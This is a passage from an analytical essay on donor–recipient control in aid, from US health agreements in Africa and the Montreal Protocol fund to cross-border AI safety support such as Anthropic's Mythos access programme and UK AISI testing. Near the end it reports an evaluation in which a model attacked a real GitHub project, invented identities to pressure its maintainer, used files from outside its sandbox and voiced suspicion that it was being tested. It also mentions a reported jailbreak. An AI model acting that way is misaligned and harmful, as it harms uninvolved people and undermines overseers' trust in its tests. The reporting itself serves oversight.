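| Country | Dispute | Outcome by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Court cases over patient data, consultation and cost | Signed in December 2025; free to proceed since October 2026 while an appeal continues |
| Zambia | Samples, patient data and an alleged link to minerals | Signed in October 2026, after the United States dropped the sample terms |
| Zimbabwe | Samples, data and sovereignty | Refused; American health programmes ended in September 2026 |
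| Ghana | Health data | Refused |
| Namibia | Samples and data, according to local media | Refused; the United States is phasing out its HIV funding |

**Zimbabwe** decided early and in private to end talks on US health funding. A letter dated 23 December 2025, which later leaked, told officials that President Emmerson Mnangagwa wanted them to stop negotiating. The letter called the memorandum "clearly lop-sided" and a threat to the country's independence, according to Zawya's *US to halt $367mln health funding to Zimbabwe after deal collapse*. The public learned of the break two months later, based on the dates in allAfrica's *U.S. to End $367m Health Aid Program in Zimbabwe After Talks Collapse* (2026).

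Zimbabwe's government spokesman, Nick Mangwana, complained that the United States wanted virus samples and data on epidemics but would not share its own data or guarantee access to any resulting vaccine. Indonesia had made the same objection, but without the demand for reciprocity. The day before, Pamela Tremont, the American ambassador, had said that the deal would have been the largest potential health investment in Zimbabwe by any international partner. According to AP, she added that 1.2 million people were receiving HIV treatment through American-supported programmes. Zimbabwe's College of Public Health Physicians wanted the talks to continue because otherwise patients might miss treatment and resistant strains of HIV might spread.

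Mutsaka (2026) reported in *A data-sharing clause derailed US-Zimbabwe health talks* that American funding stopped at the end of September 2026. Tremont said she respected a "sovereign decision", according to ZimLive's *US ends health programmes in Zimbabwe after government rejects MOU* (2026).

Zimbabwe refused even though its hospitals are so short of supplies that patients often bring their own bandages, so a state need not be rich to refuse. But it gave up less than the headline figure suggests. The offer came to about $73 million a year, compared with an average of nearly $100 million a year since 2006, and the agreement would have required Zimbabwe to spend more of its own money. The two governments had also been on bad terms for more than twenty years. The case weakens wealth as a general explanation for refusal, but it doesn't prove that status is the right one.

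**Zambia** objected at least as strongly and eventually signed. The two sides had expected to sign in December 2025, but Health Policy Watch reported that the talks faltered when the United States made the deal conditional on access to Zambian copper and cobalt, according to allAfrica's *Trump's African Health Strategy Falters*. In May 2026 the foreign minister, Mulambo Haimbe, called the data terms "unconscionable" and accused Washington of linking the money to minerals. The American ambassador at the time denied it, according to MyJoyOnline's *Zambia signs US health deal after disputes over data-sharing*. Zambia's health minister, Roma Chilengi, later said that even the first draft had contained no such clause. Both ministers could be right if American officials raised minerals in conversation but not in the text of the health deal.

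The final agreement does not require Zambia to send samples or individual patient records. Zambia signed a separate deal on data, but Chilengi said it covered only the information needed to monitor the programmes. The United States committed $1.52 billion and Zambia $975 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Zambia sign $2.49B health financing pact* (2026).

Kenya had already shown that the sample terms were negotiable. Devex's *Kenya limits US access to disease outbreak data in new bilateral deal* reports that Kenya signed no specimen agreement and said it would release data only on request, with its regulators' approval and in connection with US-supported work. The United States still promised it about $1.6 billion. It isn't clear whether American negotiators offered Zimbabwe similar terms. If they didn't, they may have lost a partner over a demand they were willing to drop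 elsewhere.

In Kenya, the opposition came from outside the government. A few days after the signing, the Consumers Federation of Kenya asked the High Court to stop the health agreement with the United States. It argued that nobody had consulted the public and that the deal breached Kenyan data protection laws (Africanews, *Kenyan court halts rollout of $1.6bn health deal with the United States*, 2025). Senator Okiya Omtatah brought a second case, partly over the cost to the budget. The court suspended the transfer of health data, and further orders on 19 December blocked the programme. The federation later tried to withdraw its petition, but the court refused because the case concerned the public interest (allAfrica, *Court Blocks COFEK Bid to Withdraw US-Kenya Health Data Case*).

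The Court of Appeal lifted the block on the Kenya-U.S. health agreement on 9 October 2026. Both sides had argued that the harm they feared was irreversible. The federation said no Kenyan court could recall data once it had gone abroad, according to Africanews' *Court suspends Kenya-U.S. $2.5 billion health cooperation deal* (2025). The judges gave more weight to patients who might die without treatment for HIV, tuberculosis or malaria, as allAfrica's *Court of Appeal Clears Kenya-U.S. Health Deal for Implementation Pending Appeal* reports. They did not decide whether the agreement was constitutional. Kenyan Digest's *Court of Appeal Lifts Block on KSh328 Billion Kenya-US Health Deal* (2026) gives 30 October as the date for the hearing on that question.

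There is less evidence on Namibia. In September the two governments announced $45 million for Namibia's HIV programme in fiscal year 2027, to be followed by technical cooperation. Mutsaka notes that they did not mention the dispute over data. The cut may have been a punishment, or the next step in a general withdrawal from countries that can afford to pay more.

In *Controversy, Secrecy And Suffering After Year One*, Cullinan (2026) counted 35 signatures and only three refusals, from Ghana, Zimbabwe and Namibia, after the strategy's first year. Governments may have signed despite disliking the terms, since most of them had just lost a large part of their American aid and few had another donor as large.

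### The case for the American terms and against them

The United States has a good reason to want samples quickly. A new virus can cross a border within days, and scientists can't make a reliable test or vaccine until they know what it is. The memorandum with Kenya sets a goal for Kenya to detect a dangerous outbreak within seven days of its start and notify the United States within one more day. At the signing in Zambia, the American chargé d'affaires, Mich Coker, said that a strong Zambian health system was a first line of defence for both countries. American officials can add that the United States is paying for many of the laboratories that would find the virus, and that a treatment developed in the United States could save lives in the country that supplied the sample.

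They also defend the larger change in how the aid works. Older programmes paid private organisations, which the administration thought kept too much for overheads. The new agreements pay governments, which are supposed to take over the cost.

Critics mostly accept that countries should share samples, but object to the terms. In *The US Bilateral Specimen Sharing Agreement in the Proposed PEPFAR MOUs* (2025), published by the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, Syam and Munoz Tellez argue that the proposed terms would leave African states more vulnerable in the next pandemic. Malawi's text gives some support to this, because second place for a new vaccine might be worth little in a pandemic, when American demand could absorb the entire supply for months. The head of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention also spoke of "huge concerns" about data and samples,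 according to Semafor's *Africa health chief says ‘huge concerns’ over data security in US deals* (2026).

The security argument is stronger for a duty to share samples quickly than for the rest of the package. A public database or a WHO laboratory could also give American scientists early warning. The right to pass samples to ten American institutions may speed up vaccine development, but it also gives American companies a head start on their competitors. The threat to stop aid has the same weakness that donors faced at Chernobyl. If the United States leaves Zimbabwe because it can't get samples, it also loses much of its chance to hear about an outbreak there.

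### Signs that came before the breakdown

In 1999 Frolov objected to NATO's bombing and wanted the programme itself to continue. Before the lasting breaks, officials objected to the whole basis of the aid. The other signs are less reliable, partly because they also appeared in deals that survived. Russia's parliament left the umbrella agreement unratified for years while the work went on, and Zambia signed ten months late. These signs appeared in both sets of cases:

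| Sign | Russia | Health agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Officials reject the basis of the deal, not one clause | October 2012, eight months before the agreement expired | Zimbabwe's letter of December 2025, two months before the public break |
| The recipient asks for equal treatment and does not get it | Requests to visit American stores in the 1990s; the proposal for an equal partnership in 2012 | Zimbabwe's complaint that the United States would not share its own data |
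| The recipient says it can manage alone | Russia's claim that it could continue the work independently | Zimbabwe's readiness to run its own HIV programme |
| Signatures or approvals stall at home | No ratification by the Duma; long delays over project agreements | Zambia's missed signing date; Kenya's court orders |
| The donor is already reducing its money | Congress moved funds from Russia to other countries | Most countries faced large cuts from earlier American aid |

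## Funds in which donors and recipients share the vote

Russia asked the United States for an equal partnership in 2012, and Zimbabwe called its proposed health agreement lop-sided in 2025. An international fund can respond to such complaints by giving recipients half the seats on the committee that spends the money. The best-known example is probably the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries to give up chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

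In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. Emissions from a refrigerator factory in one country thin the ozone over every country, so rich states had a reason to pay for cuts elsewhere. *The Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (Kelly 2004), a case study for the World Bank's evaluation department, reports that the original treaty offered poorer countries no money and that they were dissatisfied with it. In June 1990 the parties amended the treaty to create the Multilateral Fund. A developing country qualifies for help if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main ozone-depleting chemicals per person per year.

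### How either group can block a decision

The parties to the protocol set the Fund's overall policy and, every three years, its budget. An Executive Committee of 14 countries approves projects. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee*, recipients and donors have seven seats each. Each group selects its own members for one-year terms, and the chair alternates between the groups.

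The committee first tries to reach consensus. If it cannot, a proposal needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting, including a majority of the recipients and a majority of the donors. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10*, the part of the treaty that governs the Fund, sets the same test for votes among all the parties.

If the recipients propose a higher payment for converting refrigerator factories and all 14 members vote, the proposal needs at least ten votes to reach two-thirds. Those votes must include at least four from donors and four from recipients.

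| Recipients in favour | Donors in favour | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 10 | Fails: no majority of donors |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | Passes |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | Fails: less than two-thirds |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | Fails: no majority of recipients |

Four members of either group can therefore block a proposal that the other ten members support. Under the two-thirds rule alone, seven united recipients would need three donors' votes, and requiring a majority in each group raises that number to four. Opponents have to vote no, because abstentions don't count. If three of the four opposing donors in the first row abstained, the proposal would pass with ten of the 11 votes cast.

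A donor that pays a fifth of the budget has one vote, the same as the smallest donor on the committee. *Financing environmental policies in the South* describes this equality between rich and poor countries as "an almost revolutionary precedent". According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Executive Committee*, the rule ensures that neither group dominates. The rule probably matters most during negotiations, since the committee has traditionally made decisions by consensus without a formal vote.

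### What the Fund pays for

Article 10 entitles recipients to their "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying with the treaty. The Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs* includes patents, new equipment, retraining, the early closure of factories and, for a limited period, higher running costs. The committee must choose the most cost-effective option, check that nobody claims the same cost twice and consider any savings.

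For example, a hypothetical factory spends $1 million on new machines and $100,000 on retraining, and its new chemical costs an extra $50,000 a year. The committee agrees to cover two years of that extra cost. The machines save $60,000 over the same period, so the grant is $1.14 million, which should leave the owner no better or worse off.

Paying to close factories could tempt someone to build one just to get the grant. The list allows cut-off dates on compensation for closed capacity, so the committee could refuse to pay for factories built after a given date.

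### Who proposes and checks the projects

A recipient's national ozone office, the government unit responsible for the treaty, prepares each project with an outside agency. The main agencies are the World Bank and three United Nations bodies, which cover development, the environment and industry. The recipient can choose its agency, according to MOPAN's *Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2020), an assessment by a network of 19 governments that fund international organisations.

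The Fund's secretariat in Montreal, with 13 professional and 10 support staff, then examines the technical case and the costs. The committee itself assesses any project above $500,000. A recipient that disagrees with a decision on a smaller project can ask the committee to review it.

Donors and recipients each also have some rights outside the committee. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IX*, which contains the Fund's terms of reference, bars the Fund from financing an activity without the consent of the government concerned. A donor may spend up to 20 per cent of its contribution through its own aid agencies.

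For a national phase-out plan, the committee approves the whole sum in principle and pays it in instalments. The country must report its progress before each instalment after the first, usually with an independent check that it met its targets. The Pentagon adopted a similar phased system only after its two failed plants in Russia.

### What the evaluators found

By December 2003 donors had paid in nearly $1.6 billion, which supported about 4,600 projects and activities in 134 countries, according to ICF Consulting's *Evaluation of the financial mechanism of the Montreal Protocol* (2004).

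ICF International's *Evaluation of the Financial Mechanism of the Montreal Protocol* (2012) credits projects from 1993 to 2011 with ending 256,153 ODP tonnes of consumption and 192,628 of production. ODP tonnes weight each chemical by how much it harms ozone relative to CFC-11, a gas once common in foams and refrigeration. The two totals overlap because a recipient country may both make and use the same chemical.

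Every recipient that reported its consumption for 2010 had complied with that year's ban on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the group that includes CFC-11. Completed projects slightly exceeded their targets, though they took 31 months on average instead of the planned 20. ICF International also rated support for national institutions as the most effective kind of non-investment help, which fits Keohane and Levy's emphasis on recipients' capacity.

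MOPAN also assessed the fund favourably. It put the fund's income from 1991 to 2019 at $4 billion and found that project delays had not caused any recipient to miss a treaty deadline. A panel of donor and recipient governments oversaw ICF International's work and commented on its drafts, so its praise deserves some caution. MOPAN's members are mostly donors, which have a reason to look for waste. Neither evaluator estimated how much the recipients would have cut without the grants.

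The most serious setback was an unexpected rise in CFC-11 emissions from 2012, after countries had reported that they no longer produced the chemical. Emissions probably rose because foam makers in eastern Asia had gone back to using it. MOPAN cites an estimate that this would have required 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes of new production a year, a large reversal compared with the 192,628 tonnes of production that ICF International credited the Fund with ending. Scientists discovered the increase by measuring the atmosphere, which did not require permission to enter factories.

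The Fund still operates, and it now also pays for cuts in hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate but do not deplete the ozone layer. The Fund reports in *Pioneering environmental change* that it has provided $4.5 billion in grants. In 2025 the committee approved $138.2 million for 286 projects (Multilateral Fund, 2025). The campaign group EIA (2025) complained that the Fund was spending too little of its budget.

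### The Global Environment Facility

The Global Environment Facility gives more weight to financial contributions. According to the *Instrument for the Establishment of the Restructured Global Environment Facility*, it began as a pilot programme inside the World Bank, and its participants agreed in 1992 to change how it was run. The restructured Council has 32 members: 16 from developing countries, 14 from developed countries and two from central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union.

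If the Council cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a double majority, meaning support from 60 per cent of the participating states and from states that account for 60 per cent of total contributions. Donors that together contributed more than 40 per cent of the money can block a decision, however few they are, and so can recipients that make up more than 40 per cent of the participants. With 180 participants, for example, 108 would have to agree, so 73 could block.

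A large donor therefore has more influence here, and a small donor less, than in the Multilateral Fund, where a donor needs three others on the committee to block a proposal. In both funds, donors cannot impose a decision that the recipients all oppose.

### The center for former weapons scientists

The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) paid weapons scientists in the former Soviet Union to do civilian research, so that they would be less tempted to sell their skills abroad. Its founding parties were the United States, Japan, Russia and the European Communities. The Communities acted as one party under the agreement published on EUR-Lex. Each party had one vote on the Governing Board, which generally decided by consensus, according to the text reprinted by the National Academies Press. Projects also needed the written consent of the country where the scientists would work.

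Russia left the ISTC even though it had an equal vote, a veto and the headquarters in Moscow. The *Statute of the International Science and Technology Center* (1994) shows that the parties began by applying the agreement provisionally. Russia never ratified it, and President Dmitry Medvedev ordered the withdrawal in August 2010. The withdrawal took effect in 2015, and the Center moved to Kazakhstan.

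Medvedev's order came two years before Russia refused to renew the umbrella agreement, early in its wider withdrawal from Western help. This weakens the idea that equal votes would have kept Russia in the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme. By 2010 Russia could pay its own scientists, so a veto over how foreigners spent their money was worth much less to it. Equal votes may also have done little for Russian pride, since the Center's purpose was still to spend foreign money on helping Russian scientists.

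### The Amazon Fund

Donors have no vote in Brazil's Amazon Fund, which pays for projects to reduce deforestation. A presidential decree of August 2008 put BNDES, a state development bank, in charge of the money. It also created a guiding committee of representatives from the federal government, state governments and civil society groups, and a technical committee to check the figures for emissions from deforestation. Norway, by far the largest donor, based its payments on how much those emissions had fallen. It did not choose projects, but it could rely on independent checks and on a guiding committee with members from outside the federal government.

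In April 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro signed a decree that abolished many federal councils, including both of the fund's committees. His government also wanted to use some of the money to compensate landowners. In August Norway suspended a payment of about $33 million and said Brazil had broken their agreement. BNDES approved no new projects for more than three years, although it still held roughly 3 billion reais. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva restored the committees on his first day in office, 1 January 2023, and donors resumed their support.

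The Amazon Fund's committees were easier to abolish because they rested on a Brazilian decree, whereas the Multilateral Fund's voting rules come from a treaty that no single government can cancel. Norway's only strong remedy was to stop paying, and that did not protect the forest. Clearing in the Brazilian Amazon rose from about 7,500 square kilometres in 2018 to more than 10,000 in each of the next four years. The committees came back because Brazil elected a different president, though the promise of donor money gave him another reason to restore them.

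### Did equal votes cause the Montreal fund's success?

Equal votes may have helped bring developing countries into the Montreal Protocol. The treaty had included trade penalties for non-members since 1987, but China and India joined only in 1991 and 1992, after the parties had agreed to create the Fund. The threat of losing trade was therefore not enough by itself, at least in the first few years. However, the Fund offered money and equal votes together, so the timing does not show whether China and India would have accepted a fund that donors controlled.

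The problem was also easier than most that other donors faced. Chemical companies could supply substitutes, so a grant could pay for a known change in a factory. Officials could measure the chemicals in tonnes, and inspectors did not need to see military secrets. Countries that stayed outside risked losing trade. Donors were giving up the same chemicals at home, which made it harder for recipients to complain of unequal treatment.

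These features probably made it easier for donors to share control. In the invented example of the dangerous store, the donor could give up control if the recipient was likely enough to finish the job. Known technology and measurable results make that more likely without intrusive inspections. If so, some of the success that people attribute to the shared vote comes from the nature of the problem.

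Opinions differ on how far other funds can copy the model. DeSombre (2000) subtitled *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* "Particularly Remarkable, and Remarkably Particular". ICF International thought the model might work for some other environmental agreements. The negotiators included a clause in Article 10 that left open future arrangements for other environmental problems.

A proper test of voting rules would compare two funds that have the same problem but different rules, and the problems of the four funds here differ too much for that comparison. But the Multilateral Fund shows that recipients with a veto can still close factories on schedule, which counts against any claim that a donor must control the spending to get results.

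### Accountability to the donor's taxpayers

Ministers answer to their own parliaments for public money, but a shared committee can spend it against their wishes. A project passes with the support of six recipients and four donors, even if the other three donors provide most of the money. A donor without a seat that year cannot vote on the project.

Some of MOPAN's criticisms support this objection. A single official ran the Fund's evaluations, and the head of the secretariat kept some control over that official's travel and choice of consultants. The evaluations mostly checked whether projects had met their targets and seldom explained why things went wrong. Outsiders also found the Fund's documents hard to follow, so a member of parliament would have had trouble finding out what the money had achieved.

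Donors can reply that they still have strong protection as a group. Four of their seven committee members can block any project, auditors examine the accounts every year, and the parties renegotiate the budget every three years. A donor can also pay late. ICF Consulting found that donors had paid more than 92 per cent of their agreed contributions for 1991 to 2003, but that 20 of the 51 still owed money. Some of the arrears arose because the Fund's treasurer had not always requested payment.

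Nor does sole control guarantee accountability, since the Pentagon had not formally evaluated any of its finished threat reduction projects by 2005.

The reply is strongest where outsiders can measure the result, as they can with ozone-depleting chemicals. A parliament can then judge the Fund by how much the country has cut, even if it dislikes some of the projects. It would have much less evidence for judging work on a store of warheads, because the recipient controls access to the site and could use its votes to block a proposal for better access.

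## AI safety support now offered across borders

AI has no equivalent of the Multilateral Fund. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has called for a $3 billion fund to build AI capacity in developing countries, but it is still a proposal. By late 2026, cross-border safety support consisted mainly of American companies giving selected foreign organisations access to models that can find security flaws, a British public institute testing American companies' models, and governments, companies and charities paying for safety research abroad.

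Sales, regulation and diplomacy can look like assistance but are separate categories. A company makes a sale when it charges a foreign bank its normal price for a model. A government regulates when it forbids the company to serve that bank. Two governments practise diplomacy when they agree to warn each other about accidents but don't pay for or repair anything in each other's country. An arrangement can also change category, as Anthropic's Mythos programme did when it was a gift, a sale and the target of regulation within a few months.

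### What Anthropic gives to defenders

Anthropic, an American AI developer, announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it.

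Attackers could use the same skill, so Anthropic first offered the model to organisations that maintain important software. Apple, Google, Microsoft and eight others were launch partners, and more than 40 further organisations got access. Each controls software whose flaws could let an attack harm outsiders as well as itself. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members and estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

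Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits to cover much of the early use, and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Spread evenly over the roughly 200 members, the credits would come to about $500,000 each. They are in-kind assistance, like the Pentagon's cranes and railcars. Anthropic valued them at its own prices, so they probably cost it less than $100 million. After the credits, the programme would become a sale to vetted members, who would pay $25 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced. In August Anthropic set aside another $35 million in credits for groups that secure open-source software.

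By June members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. This figure has the same weakness as the Pentagon's count of deactivated warheads, because someone still has to fix each flaw. Anthropic wrote that checking, reporting and patching had become the bottleneck. In a joint report cited by CyberScoop, three security organisations expected attackers using AI to outpace patching in the near term.

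### Who chooses the recipients

Anthropic picked the first members itself, but when it proposed adding about 70 organisations in April, the White House objected. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic's Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*, officials were concerned about security. Some also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without slowing the government's own use of the model. A donor's government may therefore compete with foreign recipients for the same limited computing power.

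The June expansion followed what Anthropic called several weeks of close collaboration with its partners, the software industry and the US government. The new members came from more than 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a Financial Times list that includes Australia, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, all friendly to the United States. Organisations had lobbied Anthropic for access for the previous two months, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

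OpenAI, another American developer, was already running a similar two-tier system. Axios reports that it vetted security researchers and organisations to decide who could use the models most useful to them. In September it said it would widen access through a programme called Daybreak. Like Anthropic, OpenAI decides who counts as a defender. The record of disputes with foreign governments is much fuller for Anthropic, partly because the US government singled out its models.

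### The order against foreign users

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Fable 5 is a more restricted version of Mythos 5 for general use. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter ordering the suspension, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

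DW reports that the administration was concerned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse such systems. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the letter gave no details. It believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get round the model's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration of the technique, which uncovered a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

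Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the jailbreak was. The two were also on bad terms. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company tried to bar its use in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Critics accused the administration of overreach.

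Whether or not the order was justified, it was badly suited to its purpose. It was aimed at foreigners but also took the model away from American defenders. The 2002 freeze on threat reduction money had a similar fault, since it stopped work unrelated to Russia's biological weapons.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). Four days later it lifted the controls. Fable 5 could return to general use, but Mythos 5 came back only for a limited group of approved American organisations, as Kumari describes in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Most of the ban's effect on foreign users therefore continued after it had legally ended. The order named only the two new models, so foreign members of Glasswing could presumably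 keep using the older Preview.

### The European Union's request

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited more than three months for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic proposed giving it access in late May, after EU lobbying. ENISA still had no access on 2 June, when SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) repeated a Financial Times report that ENISA and NATO had received it. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the offer began months of argument over the type and scope of ENISA's access, and that the American restrictions made the talks harder.

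In September the European Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Anthropic had released a newer version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, but the Commission's spokesman said ENISA would not have it. Access to Mythos 5 was still useful because an older model finds real flaws, but a defender using it may miss flaws that an attacker with a model as new as Mythos 5.1 can find. Donors of fences and cameras had no comparable problem, because these do not become obsolete within months.

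### The terms since October

On 6 October Anthropic replaced most of its case-by-case choices with published rules. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised mock attacks and the tools for them | Authorised mock attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
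| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Time to decide | Two days | Two weeks, or longer when demand is high | No target |

Anthropic reviews every application for the top tier "in collaboration with the US government". A foreign company that wants the strongest tools to test its own country's power grid therefore has to satisfy both Anthropic and US officials. Existing members of Project Glasswing move into the top tier.

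Applicants pay for their Claude plans, so this is mainly a commercial service. Published criteria are an improvement for foreign applicants because they show what evidence to collect. But unlike recipients in the Multilateral Fund, these applicants don't get a vote on the criteria.

Members of Glasswing agreed to share what they learned with each other as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. The verification programme normally requires Anthropic to retain customers' data to watch for misuse. An operator that uses the model to look for security flaws in a national payment system may therefore leave a record of them with a foreign company. Russia had a similar reason to hide the addresses of its warhead stores. Anthropic retains no data for some customers, and plans to let others hold the records in cloud systems they control.

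When Anthropic announced Glasswing and its expansion, it did not say who would pay if a faulty patch brought down a hospital's computers or if a member's employee used the model for an attack. Private contracts may cover this. No public dispute over it has emerged, perhaps because there has not yet been a large accident.

Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees a breach of its policies. The US government can also stop the service. It did so in June, with far less than the 90 days' notice that the Nunn-Lugar umbrella agreement provides for.

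Anthropic also helps outsiders by giving them a model's results without direct access to the model. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic argues that the worst risk comes from users who can steer the model directly. Customers of its Claude Security service instead submit their own code and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, which a person must approve. Enterprise customers can use the newest version, Mythos 5.2, through this service without joining the verification programme, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The arrangement resembles the information barriers built for plutonium inspections, but it protects Anthropic's model much better than the customer's code, which the customer still has to hand over.

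Users in the United States have had better access. On 30 November, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced that American public bodies could use Mythos 5.2 in a cloud service built for the US government.

### British tests of American models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models from American developers for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. British taxpayers fund AISI's staff and expertise, and the developers provide access to their models. Britain is the donor and the developers are the recipients, since they control the hazard. The testing is assistance rather than regulation because developers agree to it voluntarily and British law does not require it.

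A company gets a free check by specialists, but it gives up some secrecy and risks an embarrassing report. Before Fable 5 launched, AISI joined the US government and private testers in trying to break the model's safeguards. Together with Anthropic's own teams, they spent thousands of hours on this.

Anthropic then left AISI out of the tests of Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* calls this the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, and notes that similar American organisations got access. British officials worried about a wider "protectionist" shift. Anthropic gave no public reason. AISI wrote in a letter that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

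The decision may not have been Anthropic's alone. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, reports in September claimed that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely, and AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shortly before its release. Either the request came later or it did not cover every model.

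In October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited conversations with the US government and added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI was also among the outside groups that tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before its release in November.

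So Britain's access depends on a government that neither pays for the tests nor receives the help. An outside party also blocked the Pentagon's rocket motor plant, but Britain's gap in access lasted only weeks or months, and Britain had something to offer because its testers had found problems that the developers wanted to understand.

### What a test can show

One such problem arose in July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation of Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. After failing, it submitted malicious code to a real project on the code-sharing site GitHub and invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI found that the model often acknowledged that it might harm a real person and carried on. When Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of runs, compared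 with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

The attack did not succeed, and Anthropic pointed out that the test was run without the safeguards used on its general-release models. AISI and Anthropic both published their findings on 23 October. A foreign public body could therefore publicly report serious misconduct by a company's model, whereas American inspectors at Mayak could not have published their measurements of Russian plutonium.

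The maintainer, like the farmer downwind of a reactor, had no part in the agreement. No public arrangement seems to settle whether the tester or the developer would have compensated him and the people who use his code.

Test results have also become harder to interpret. Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to contain the model. It used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of them, down from 39 per cent for Mythos 5. But it was also more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic concedes that this makes the model's behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. Better access for foreign institutes would not solve that problem alone.

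### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said his company would do the same. An evaluator who stays for months could learn things a brief test before release would miss, such as how much a company's staff rely on its models.

METR, an American research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an estimate of this kind in November. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports that METR put the speed-up of AI research inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, possibly as much as three. It isn't clear whether this work resulted from the September promise.

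Anthropic still decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's own threshold for models that speed up research. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic could not be confident of that after METR's report. They may disagree partly because the estimate was for a different internal model, though he considers the two fairly close in ability. METR supplied information but Anthropic kept the right to decide, so in Aghion and Tirole's terms, METR could gain real authority only if Anthropic lacked its own view or had to answer to someone who trusted METR more.

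An American group's work inside an American company does not count as cross-border support. The arrangement would help foreign governments if the evaluators could publish freely or if foreign institutes could send their own staff.

### Research grants

In July 2025 AISI also launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and several charities were among the first partners. By February 2026 the fund had grown to about £27 million and had chosen 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million and said its money would not influence the selection of projects.

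The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million from those companies and private donors. The Meridian Institute, an American non-profit, was its first administrator. Both funds use an intermediary to separate the companies that give money from the choice of projects, which matters because the research may embarrass a contributor.

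Neither fund seems to have had a public dispute over who decides. Small grants to willing researchers cause few of the problems the Pentagon had, because nobody has to enter a secret facility and the parties can settle publication and ownership in the grant agreement before work begins. But the researchers rarely control the systems they study. A grant makes those systems safer only if a developer adopts the results, and neither fund can require that.

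### The United States and China

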